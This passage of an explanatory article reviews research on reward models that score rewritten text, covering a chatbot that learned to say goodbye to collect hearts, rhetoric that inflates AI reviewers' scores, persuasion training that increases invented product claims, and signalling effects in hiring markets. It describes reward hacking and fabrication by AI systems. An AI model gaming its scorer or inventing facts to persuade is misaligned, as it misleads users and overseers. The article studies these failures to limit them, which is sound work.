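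Next, Han and colleagues trained three new versions of the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the best one. The three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on hearts. A KL penalty limited how far they could change. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
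|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in the real rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. The real gains were somewhat smaller, but the difference could be chance. Each version answered about a million prompts, which means roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The moderate gain is less certain (p = 0.034). Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although a few enthusiastic users can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

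The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart to a closing message, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

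Han and colleagues say this reward hacking was visible only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its farewells. But use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate version, so most of the increase came before the behaviour was obvious to someone reading the conversations.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues describe the declines as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural zero. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline on the helpfulness model, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means the baseline's reply would be preferred about 56% of the time. The rate of unsafe replies on a set of difficult prompts also rose, from 11.4% to about 12.7% in both versions.

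The score worked as Meta had trained it to, and users did give the aggressive version more hearts, but hearts had become a worse sign of a good conversation. In an A/B test that counted only hearts, the aggressive version would have won. Han and colleagues found the problem because they also measured helpfulness and read the replies. They preferred the moderate version, and suggest that future training should reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. To avoid a common failure, they had also made sure beforehand that the score had little correlation with length, and the replies didn't get noticeably longer.

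Meta had chosen hearts partly because they seemed to predict whether people would keep using the chatbot. Users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week when the share of replies they gave a heart on their first day was ten percentage points higher. That pattern was measured before this training, and a chatbot that gets hearts by saying goodbye early could weaken the link between hearts and continued use. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the three versions came back.

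## What edits change when they please the scorer

When Meta trained its chatbot to get more heart reactions, the chatbot also said goodbye more often, a side effect that was easy to count. Rewriting a person's text has other side effects, because an edit can raise the score by adding polish without substance, making the text longer, inventing or exaggerating facts, or replacing the writer's meaning and voice.

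Researchers have mostly measured these effects with chatbots as judges, not with reward models trained on outcomes. The two are trained differently, so the figures don't transfer directly. But both usually get only the text, so neither can check whether the engineer has six years in payments.

### Polish and length

A rewriter could turn the engineer's "6 yrs backend, mostly payments" into "I am a dedicated backend engineer with a strong record of delivering robust payment solutions." The new sentence is smoother but leaves out the six years of experience. It could still score higher if the scorer was trained on texts where the more fluent ones were also more detailed.

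Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, measured which features of style raise a score. They had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators received only the letter, its similarity to the job advertisement raised scores most, with nearly three times the weight of the next feature, ease of reading. A rewriter can increase this similarity by repeating phrases from the advertisement, whether or not the candidate is qualified.

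GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote the letters that followed the advertisements most closely. Evaluators gave them 0.44 points more than the average letter for the same candidate. When the evaluators also received the candidate's CV, GPT-4o-mini's letters scored 0.05 points below average. Similarity to the advertisement still raised scores, but similarity to the CV now raised them just as much.

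All nine evaluators also gave higher scores to longer letters when the other features were equal. As with polish, this is probably because longer texts usually contain more information, but a rewriter can add words without adding information. The study didn't test whether the preference holds for much longer letters, such as ones of 800 words. Its prompt asked for 350 to 400 words, and each writer's average was between 288 and 370.

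Human readers may not reward padding in the same way. It seems to have gained nothing in Ye and colleagues' crowdfunding survey.

### Research papers rewritten for AI reviewers

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much presentation alone can change a score. The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 revised each paper in full, with instructions to keep its methods, results and meaning.

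The rewriters changed six aspects of the rhetoric, one at a time and in opposite directions. For example, one version of a paper claimed novelty more boldly and another more cautiously. Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites out of 10.

Emphasising a paper's evidence more or less strongly changed reviewers' ratings the most. Drawing more attention to favourable comparisons raised the rating by 0.29 points on average, and drawing less attention to them lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference.

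Li and colleagues also gave the reviewers stricter instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewrites fell from 6.3 to 4.9, but the reviewers didn't become reliably less sensitive to rhetoric. For emphasis on evidence, the average gap between the two opposite versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

Each rewriter also made all six favourable changes at once. These are the average changes in rating under the standard instructions:

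| AI reviewer | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.29 |

Opus 4.8 raised the average rating from every reviewer, while GPT-5.5 made little difference. Running Opus 4.8 a second time on its own output increased its average gain to 0.41, and a third pass added little. Giving the rewriter an AI review of its first attempt helped no more than running it again.

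The change also depended on the original paper's rating. The next table groups the papers first by the AI reviewer's rating of the original and then by the human reviewers' rating, averaging across both rewriters and both sets of instructions.

| Original rating | Change, grouped by AI rating | Change, grouped by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
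| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

The middle column looks like the results on Blind, where weak requests rose and strong ones fell. Li and colleagues say that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, and the right-hand column suggests that it explains most of it. Human ratings don't contain the AI reviewer's chance errors, so grouping papers by human rating largely removes the regression, and the pattern nearly disappears.

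Among papers that GPT-5.5 had rated 1 to 3 as a reviewer, ratings rose by 0.58 when GPT-5.5 as rewriter made the novelty claims bolder, and by 0.50 when it made those claims more cautious.

It's less certain that only the presentation changed. Software checked that citations, equations, code and similar elements survived, but for everything else Li and colleagues relied on the rewriter to follow instructions. If some rewrites changed what a paper claimed, part of the change in rating may have been deserved.

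### When the rewriter and the scorer share a taste

A before-and-after comparison usually sets a person's draft against a model's rewrite. Suppose a text's score is the sum of its quality $q$ and a taste bonus $t$, which is the number of extra points the scorer gives for a style it favours, whatever the quality. Then

$$\text{rise in score} = (q_{\text{rewrite}} - q_{\text{draft}}) + (t_{\text{rewrite}} - t_{\text{draft}})$$

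If the rewriter tends to write in the style the scorer favours, the rewrite gets most of the bonus and the human draft gets little, so the second bracket is positive for nearly every text. With a typical bonus of 0.3 points, a rewriter that improves nothing will show an average rise of 0.3, and testing it on more drafts won't remove this error. The problem is much smaller when a developer compares two rewrites from the same model, because both get about the same bonus.

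A model may score its own writing higher than other models' writing. In the test with CVs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average letter for the same candidate, and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. Part of the difference came from the letters' general popularity, since the nine evaluators together also scored DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters 0.10 above average and GPT-5-mini's 0.12 above.

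Using another company's model as the scorer doesn't necessarily solve this. Given only the letters, Pagan and colleagues' evaluators ranked the writers fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. Measurable features of style also explained the differences between writers almost as well as which model wrote each letter. The scores seem to reflect a shared preference for certain styles more than each model's recognition of its own writing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 as a reviewer gave no gain to its own combined rewrites and a small gain to Opus 4.8's.

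A shared preference can change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV and split them into a stronger and a weaker half. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used letters by DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 more of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half than when everyone used the same model. Chance variation in the scores alone displaced about two.

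The study compares letters for the same candidate, so differences in qualifications can't explain these preferences. But Llama-3.1-8B may simply write worse letters. No human recruiter judged them, so it isn't clear how much of the preference a good recruiter would share.

Chu and Huang's reward model probably has less of this problem, because it was trained on offers that people made. It gave the rewrites from the basic workflow the same average score as the originals, whereas a chatbot biased toward gpt-5-mini's style might have scored the rewrites higher.

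### Invented and inflated facts

Specific claims are persuasive, and a scorer that receives only the text can't distinguish true claims from false ones. If "made of soft silicone" works better than "protects your watch", it also works better when the watch case is plastic. For this reason, engineers at Kuaishou decided not to train their notification-writing model on clicks.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how often this kind of training leads to false claims. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news.

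To simulate the audiences, gpt-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on pairs of messages and chose the one they preferred. Training then made the models more likely to write messages like the preferred ones. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The simulated people never received the product description, biography or news article behind a message, so they had nothing to check the message against.

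Afterwards, GPT-4o compared messages with their sources and flagged false claims. These are the results for the method that used comments:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
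| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where false claims fell by more than a quarter. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts.

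The abstract makes the sales result sound larger than it is. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The two figures also come from different training methods, the 6.3% from the simpler one and the 14.0% from the one that used comments. Qwen's result on social media is much stronger evidence, because false posts rose from about 17 to 49.

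El and Zou tested one result on people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said the pitch from the trained Llama model would make them more likely to buy. The simulated customers favored it almost exactly as often. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to human readers, at least in what they said they would buy. The test doesn't show whether people would have noticed the false claims.

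El and Zou's example of a watch case shows how exaggerating a product can lead to making up facts about it. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of. After the simpler training, the pitch included "high-quality materials", which is vague and hard to disprove. After the training that also used comments, the pitch described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description.

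### When people's own votes mislead

Using real votes removes the need for an artificial audience, but voters can also reward claims they haven't checked. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write short notes to correct misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on 2.1 million of these ratings. For each post, GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts that combine the notes people have proposed. The reward model predicts how a random jury of raters would vote on each draft. The system removes drafts that break its rules, for example by speculating or adding new links, and keeps the remaining draft with the highest predicted helpfulness.

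In a survey, 42 people compared the winning drafts with the best existing notes and preferred the drafts 75.2% of the time. The choice of posts somewhat favoured the system, because De and colleagues used only those where the reward model scored the draft higher.

In a second survey, 20 participants compared the winning draft with a random one, which tested the selection by itself. They preferred the winner in 61.5% of cases. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across both surveys, a random draft would beat the best existing note about two times in three. GPT-4o-mini's drafting would then account for more of the improvement than the scoring, but the scoring helps too.

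AI-written notes have also done well on X itself. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a system that published 1,614 notes over three months. Politically moderate raters scored them about 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than notes written by people. The advantage was smaller among raters further to the left or right.

Raters found the notes helpful, but that doesn't guarantee that the notes were accurate. De and colleagues' system doesn't check whether a linked source supports the claim beside it, and they suggest adding that check.

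In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 634 health notes that Community Notes raters had voted helpful and had GPT-4.1 check them against their sources. About a quarter failed. In 68 notes, the sources weren't relevant to the post, and another 89 misrepresented relevant sources. Two experts reviewed those 89 and found unsupported claims, misreadings and overgeneralisations.

Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluency over accuracy. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for instance by showing voters a fluent and a clumsy version of the same error. Many voters may just not open the links. The votes were still somewhat informative, since 75% of the notes voted helpful passed both checks, compared with 44% of those voted unhelpful.

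A reward model trained on these votes will learn the voters' mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained one that predicts the votes with about 81% accuracy from a note's text, without its links, so it can't tell an accurate summary of a medical study from a confident misreading. Neither could a rewriter trained on its scores.

Their study also shows how hard it is to find a neutral judge. GPT-4.1, which did the checking, also wrote notes from the same sources as the people who wrote the helpful notes. Its notes passed both checks 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the people's notes. Favouring its own notes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since notes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but GPT-4.1 might still favour the way language models write.

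### Lost meaning and voice

A reward model normally scores a rewrite without comparing it with the draft, so changing the writer's meaning lowers the score only if the new meaning is less popular. Language models also tend to replace unusual wording with more common wording, which can weaken a writer's voice because voice consists largely of unusual choices.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, three models cut the number of pronouns in students' essays by 31% to 56% and increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%, even though they were told to make only minimal edits. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

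In one essay, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay. This feedback probably isn't the main cause of changes to the content, though it may have encouraged them, because the paper reports that it reduced the models' drift.

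*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that asking AI models to keep the writer's voice when revising personal narratives made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. The instructions worked better at preventing additions, such as stylistic flourishes, than losses. The models still tended to remove contractions and first-person words.

The invented rewrite of the engineer's request has a loss of this kind, because it left out her statement that she was "really struggling". Her score rose, but that doesn't show whether she would be glad to lose the statement or whether it was what she most wanted people to know.

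Writers don't always object to such changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of whom could use a language model. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less like their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. They were also 69% more likely to produce an essay that took no side.

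The comparison isn't fully random, because participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a strong opinion may have used it more. Still, a developer who asks users only whether they are satisfied could easily miss that a tool has changed what they say.

### Who pays for a false claim

The engineer posts the request under her own account, so if the rewriter changes "mostly payments" to "led a payments team", an interviewer will ask her about the team. The employee who referred her may also lose credibility with the company. By then, the employee's offer to refer her is already in the data as a success.

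The same is true of the watch case. The platform counts the click before any customer discovers that the case isn't silicone, and the seller deals with the returns and complaints. The company that supplies the rewriter may see only a rise in clicks. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits deceptive business practices, and El and Zou argue that a pitch with an invented material could violate it. They add that the public bears much of the harm from deception, while the organisations that use these models may be held accountable only if they are found legally liable.

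The user is also best placed to catch a false claim, because she has facts that the scorer lacks. But she has to check every version, even though most will be fine. At the trained Llama model's rate of 2.6%, a shop that published 100 pitches would make false or misleading claims in two or three of them. These are easy to miss because a model usually invents plausible details, such as a silicone watch case.

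## When many writers use the same kind of help

A reward model learns which texts succeeded among the other texts of their time. One writer who follows its scores hardly changes what readers see. If thousands do, readers see a different set of texts and may start to judge them differently, so scores that were accurate for the first user can become inaccurate for everyone.

One cause is competition for a fixed number of places, where one writer can gain a place only if another loses it. Readers may also have valued good writing as a sign of effort or ability, and may stop valuing it once a tool makes it easy.

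### Ten requests for four referrals

Suppose ten people post equally good requests, and readers have four referrals to give. Each writer has a 40% chance of getting one. Then some of the writers revise their requests. Readers give out the referrals one at a time, and each time they are 1.6 times as likely to pick a given revised request as a given unrevised one.

| Writers who revise | Chance with a revision | Chance without | Total referrals |
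|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 40% | 4 |
| 1 | 55% | 38% | 4 |
| 5 | 47% | 33% | 4 |
| 9 | 41% | 28% | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | | 4 |

The first writer to revise raises her chance of a referral from 40% to 55%. A reward model could predict that 55% correctly and still be badly wrong about the group. Ten chances of 55% would add up to 5.5 referrals, but when all ten writers revise, each has a 40% chance, which adds up to only four. Everyone still has a reason to revise, because once nine have done so, the last one has only a 28% chance and can get back to 40% by joining them.

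The middle row shows a problem with testing a tool by giving it to half of the users. Those with the tool do about 15 points better than those without it, but the tool hasn't produced any extra referrals.

One employee on Blind can offer referrals to many people, so these offers aren't strictly limited. Jobs are much scarcer, as the tech worker who referred more than a thousand strangers found. A popular rewriting tool could therefore raise the recorded outcome for everyone without getting any more people hired.

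### Why a tailored letter can identify a good worker

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can convey information because it is harder for some people than for others. Economists have mostly used the idea to study education, but it also applies to cover letters.

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are able, and the employer can't tell which ones. An able applicant quickly understands what the job involves, so writing a letter tailored to it takes her $6 worth of effort, while a less able applicant needs $14 worth. The employer favours tailored letters enough to make sending one worth $10 to an applicant.

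An able applicant gains $4 by tailoring her letter. A less able one would lose $4, so he sends a generic letter. Every tailored letter therefore comes from an able applicant, and employers are right to favour tailored letters. They would be right even if the letters contained nothing useful about the job or the applicant.

Now a tool cuts the cost to $1 for everyone. Both kinds of applicant send tailored letters, and only half of those letters come from able people, the same share as among all applicants. Employers no longer have a reason to favour tailored letters, so the $10 advantage disappears. An able applicant who writes her own letter loses it too, because employers can't distinguish her letter from one written by the tool.

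A reward model trained on the old letters would still give tailored ones a high score.

### A button that writes the letter

On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans the AI Bid Writer, a button that generates a letter from the job description and information about the worker. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023.

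Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely a letter's keywords matched those in the job post, giving rarer words more weight. Before the button was introduced, one standard deviation more tailoring was associated with a 17% higher chance of selection. The absolute difference was about 0.1 percentage points, because only 0.6% of bids won. The association was a little over half as large when they compared letters by the same worker, so part of the 17% probably reflects other differences between workers who tailor their letters more and those who tailor them less.

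About 65% of workers with access tried the button, and they used it for 17% of all bids in the market. More than three quarters of these letters went out within a minute. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the button raised it by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most, which narrowed the differences between workers' letters.

After the rollout, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that an employer starts with a bidder) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell to about zero. But a reward model that had learned the 17% association would have predicted that using the button raises the chance of selection by about 22%.

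Cui and colleagues found that the advantage from tailoring had shrunk at every level of tailoring, which counts against the explanation that employers only wanted a certain amount and most letters now had it. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than new ones. Employers also gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation on the site when choosing whom to contact. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favours established workers over newcomers.

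The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened by 36% for letters written without the button, compared with 70% for letters written with it. The signalling argument would lead us to expect this if employers can't reliably identify the machine's letters. But some of the workers who didn't use the button were probably using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the button arrived. Comparing the whole market before and after the button's arrival therefore can't separate its effect from that of other AI tools.

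Total hiring didn't visibly change. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and completed work stayed about the same, and so did wages. Access to the button may have increased workers' callbacks by about 5%, though Cui and colleagues consider this estimate fragile. If the button did help its users get jobs, other workers probably missed out on those jobs.

Editing a machine-written letter may still help. When workers spent about three minutes longer on one, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. The editing didn't necessarily cause the difference, because workers may spend longer on jobs that suit them.

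### What a customised application was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the same site over a longer period, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

A language model graded applications on nine questions. Five ask about customisation, such as whether the worker has understood the goal of the task, and count double. The other four cover general qualities such as clear English. An application that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for customisation. The total runs from 0 to 18.

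A reward model would learn from past successful applications, but Galdin and Silbert chose not to train a model this way. They argue that the features that predict success depend on how workers and employers behave at the time, so a model trained before language models arrived wouldn't be a valid measure afterward.

They also timed how long each worker took between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. A worker's applications scored higher when she had spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A high score was therefore a sign of effort, which in turn predicted good work. But among applications written with the button, those that took longer scored lower. Scores also stopped predicting five-star work.

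These changes are all observed. The first two rows compare the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the months after late March 2024. The other rows compare that same earlier period with the whole period after the release.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
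| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a job leads to a hire, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

An application scoring one standard deviation higher had the same advantage as one with a bid $25.67 lower. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers still favoured customised applications in 2024, but by 42% less.

The last three rows resemble the example with four referrals. Applications improved by the old standard, but each one's chance of success fell by more than half because twice as many people were competing for slightly fewer hires. A probability calibrated in 2022 would be more than double the actual chance. Language models may not be the main cause of the extra applications, since Cui and colleagues saw no large jump when the button was introduced.

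None of this shows whether employers ended up with worse workers. To estimate the effect, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market in which applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The hiring rate falls by 1.5%, and the average winning bid falls by 5%. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose to rivals who bid less when employers can't recognise their ability.

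The simulation is an extreme case because it removes all of the signal's value, while the observed value fell by less than half. Galdin and Silbert also infer ability in the model from the effort workers put into applications and the prices they ask, rather than measuring their work directly.

### When clearer writing helps everyone

Better writing can also raise the total. Suppose readers gave only four referrals. Two more readers work at companies that need payments engineers, but they passed over two engineers whose requests didn't mention their field. If all ten writers make their requests clearer, those readers refer the two engineers and the total rises to six.

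*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) calls this the clarity view and contrasts it with the signalling view. The experiment included 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021. A random half had software that flagged errors and suggested better wording as they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The software couldn't write a profile for them.

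Employers hired the people with the software 8% more often, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) gives a confidence interval of 3% to 13% for the rise in hiring.

If good writing had mainly been a sign of ability, the software should have led employers to hire people who then disappointed them. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that it did. In the earlier version, the average private rating was 8.84 out of 10 with the software and 8.835 without it.

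The ratings are good evidence against a large decline in quality across all hires, but weaker evidence about the extra hires. Hiring rose 8%, so only about 7% of the hires in the group with the software are extra. If employers had rated those a point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen to about 8.76, still inside the reported interval of 8.74 to 8.94. Van Inwegen and colleagues say they would probably have detected extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, but that is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

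The experiment also can't show that total hiring rose. It compares people with and without the software in the same market, so some or all of the gain could have come at the expense of other workers, as in the middle row of the referral example. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect such displacement to be small and think it might even be welcome if newcomers take jobs from established workers.

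The two kinds of tool may also have different effects. A grammar checker improves a profile that someone writes once and uses for many applications, whereas the AI Bid Writer replaces the effort of studying a particular job. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers valued customisation highly but had no detectable preference for general qualities such as clear English. Correcting grammar may therefore destroy much less information than automatic tailoring.

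The effect can differ between groups of writers using the same tool. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing. Giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate at screening them, but accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. In the paper's model, the result depends on whether AI improves experts' applications more than non-experts'. Accuracy may have improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries because weak English had been hiding some people's expertise.

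Researchers would need to compare whole markets with different shares of writers using a rewriting tool to find out whether it creates matches or only redistributes them. If it creates matches, the total should rise with the share of users. If the number of places is fixed, the total should stay level while people without the tool do worse. If the tool reduces the signalling value of writing, good writing should become a poorer predictor of good work after the match, as it did on Freelancer.com. If the tool mainly makes texts clearer, they should predict good work at least as well as before.

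Nobody has published such a comparison for referral requests. The posts in Chu and Huang's data date from 2024, when people on Blind could already use chatbots to write requests, so their reward model may have learned from readers who were already somewhat sceptical of polished ones. But the data doesn't cover how readers would respond if most requests came from the same rewriter.

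## Limiting how far the score steers the rewriter

The simplest protection against a faulty score is to give it less influence over the rewrite. Chu and Huang do this by leaving gpt-5-mini untrained, since errors in the reward model can only harm a rewrite if the score was used to produce or choose it. Training is the strongest way to use a score, but weaker uses also favour texts that the reward model overrates.

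### Seven uses of a score

The table runs roughly from the weakest pressure to the strongest.

| Use | What the score decides | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Report after the fact | Nothing | Nearly always, if readers of the report know the figure is a prediction |
| Veto | Which rewrites to discard for scoring far below the draft | The model ranks similar texts better than chance |
| Choice between two versions | Whether the draft or the rewrite goes out | Someone has tested the model on machine-written text |
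| Best-of-n | Which of n rewrites goes out | The same, with n small if training data is scarce |
| Repeated revision | When the rewriting stops | The developer limits the rounds and uses a different judge at the end |
| Selecting prompts or examples | How the rewriter writes for everyone | Real readers confirm the gain |
| Training | The rewriter's parameters | New outcomes arrive quickly, and someone checks facts and quality separately |

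The figures from Blind show how quickly the score's influence grows as selection gets stricter. In the basic workflow, rewrites scored the same as the drafts on average, and individual changes probably had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, discarding every rewrite that scores more than 15 points below its draft would raise the average change from zero to 1.7 points. Keeping whichever version scores higher would raise it to 4.3 points.

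The rewriter is equally good in all of these cases. If the reward model's probabilities are as accurate for rewrites as for human requests, the 4.3-point rise is a real gain, because the system is discarding worse versions. If the probabilities carry no information about the quality of rewrites, the whole rise is error. A developer who reports a rise after this kind of selection should also report the average before selection.

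Revising until the score rises lets the score steer the rewriter even more. For a draft with an average score, about half of these rewrites would score higher, so the loop would take two tries on average and always report success.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested repeated revision of essays, with a language model as the judge. The judge scored the original essays about as people did, but scored the revised ones much higher. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and it seemed more likely to appear when the writer and the judge saw the same earlier text. That is a good reason to have the final version scored by a judge that took no part in the revisions.

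### Choosing a prompt is also optimisation

A developer might write 20 prompts, run each on some drafts and keep the prompt with the highest average score. The language model's parameters stay the same, but the developer has still searched for text that the reward model rates highly.

Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good, and the developer tests each on a different 100 drafts. With a standard deviation of 11 points per draft, each average has a standard error of 1.1 points. The best of the 20 averages will be about two points too high by luck. Running the winning prompt on new drafts would reveal this.

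New drafts wouldn't reveal an error in the reward model itself, such as overrating exclamation marks. Choosing a prompt is more like training than best-of-n, because a new prompt changes what the rewriter writes for every user. The same is true of examples chosen by score, such as those in Chu and Huang's retriever.

A developer who changes words in the prompt by hand and keeps each change that raises the average score is doing the same thing as an automatic search, only more slowly, and runs into the same problem. If the developer records how many prompts they tried, others can at least judge how much of the gain might be luck.

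### What a developer gives up by not training

Training on a score has produced some of the better results with real users. Meta's ad rewriter trained this way got a 6.7% higher click rate than one trained only to imitate good examples, and Baidu reported 9.19% more conversions per view.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compares training a language model with changing only its prompts. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. A stronger model graded the results in place of a human expert. Training on these grades raised them by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 points for the plans. Improving only the prompts, using the grader's comments, gave no gain on the stories and a quarter of the gain from training on the plans.

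Training also means each ad takes less computation to rewrite, because a trained rewriter can produce in one attempt a version comparable to the one best-of-16 selects from 16.

Ye and Benton's gains came from training on the expert's own grades, which were the real target in the experiment. When they trained on a weaker model's grades instead, they got only 8% of the gain on the stories and 39% on the plans. Even with the expert's grades, they had to stop training early because the models' outputs became too alike.

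A company with many users can also find out when training has gone wrong. Meta could measure clicks for tens of thousands of advertisers, who could reject a bad suggestion or replace the ad the next day. Chu and Huang had about 14,000 old requests and couldn't post rewrites, and a job seeker who posts a poor request may not get a second look. Leaving the rewriter untrained was the right choice for Blind, but not necessarily for Facebook ads.

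### Keeping a second scorer out of the process

A developer can hold back a second reward model to catch errors that only the first one has, as Meta did when choosing among saved copies of its rewriter.

The second model becomes less useful as a check each time it influences a choice. If a developer compares 50 saved copies of the rewriter and keeps the one it scores highest, that score is too high, as in best-of-50 sampling, because the selection favors copies the model overrates. The final figure should come from some other measure.

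The second model's accuracy also matters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that when one model stands in for true quality, its mistakes look like mistakes shared by all the other scorers. If it rates a text two points too low, every other scorer appears to rate that text two points too high.

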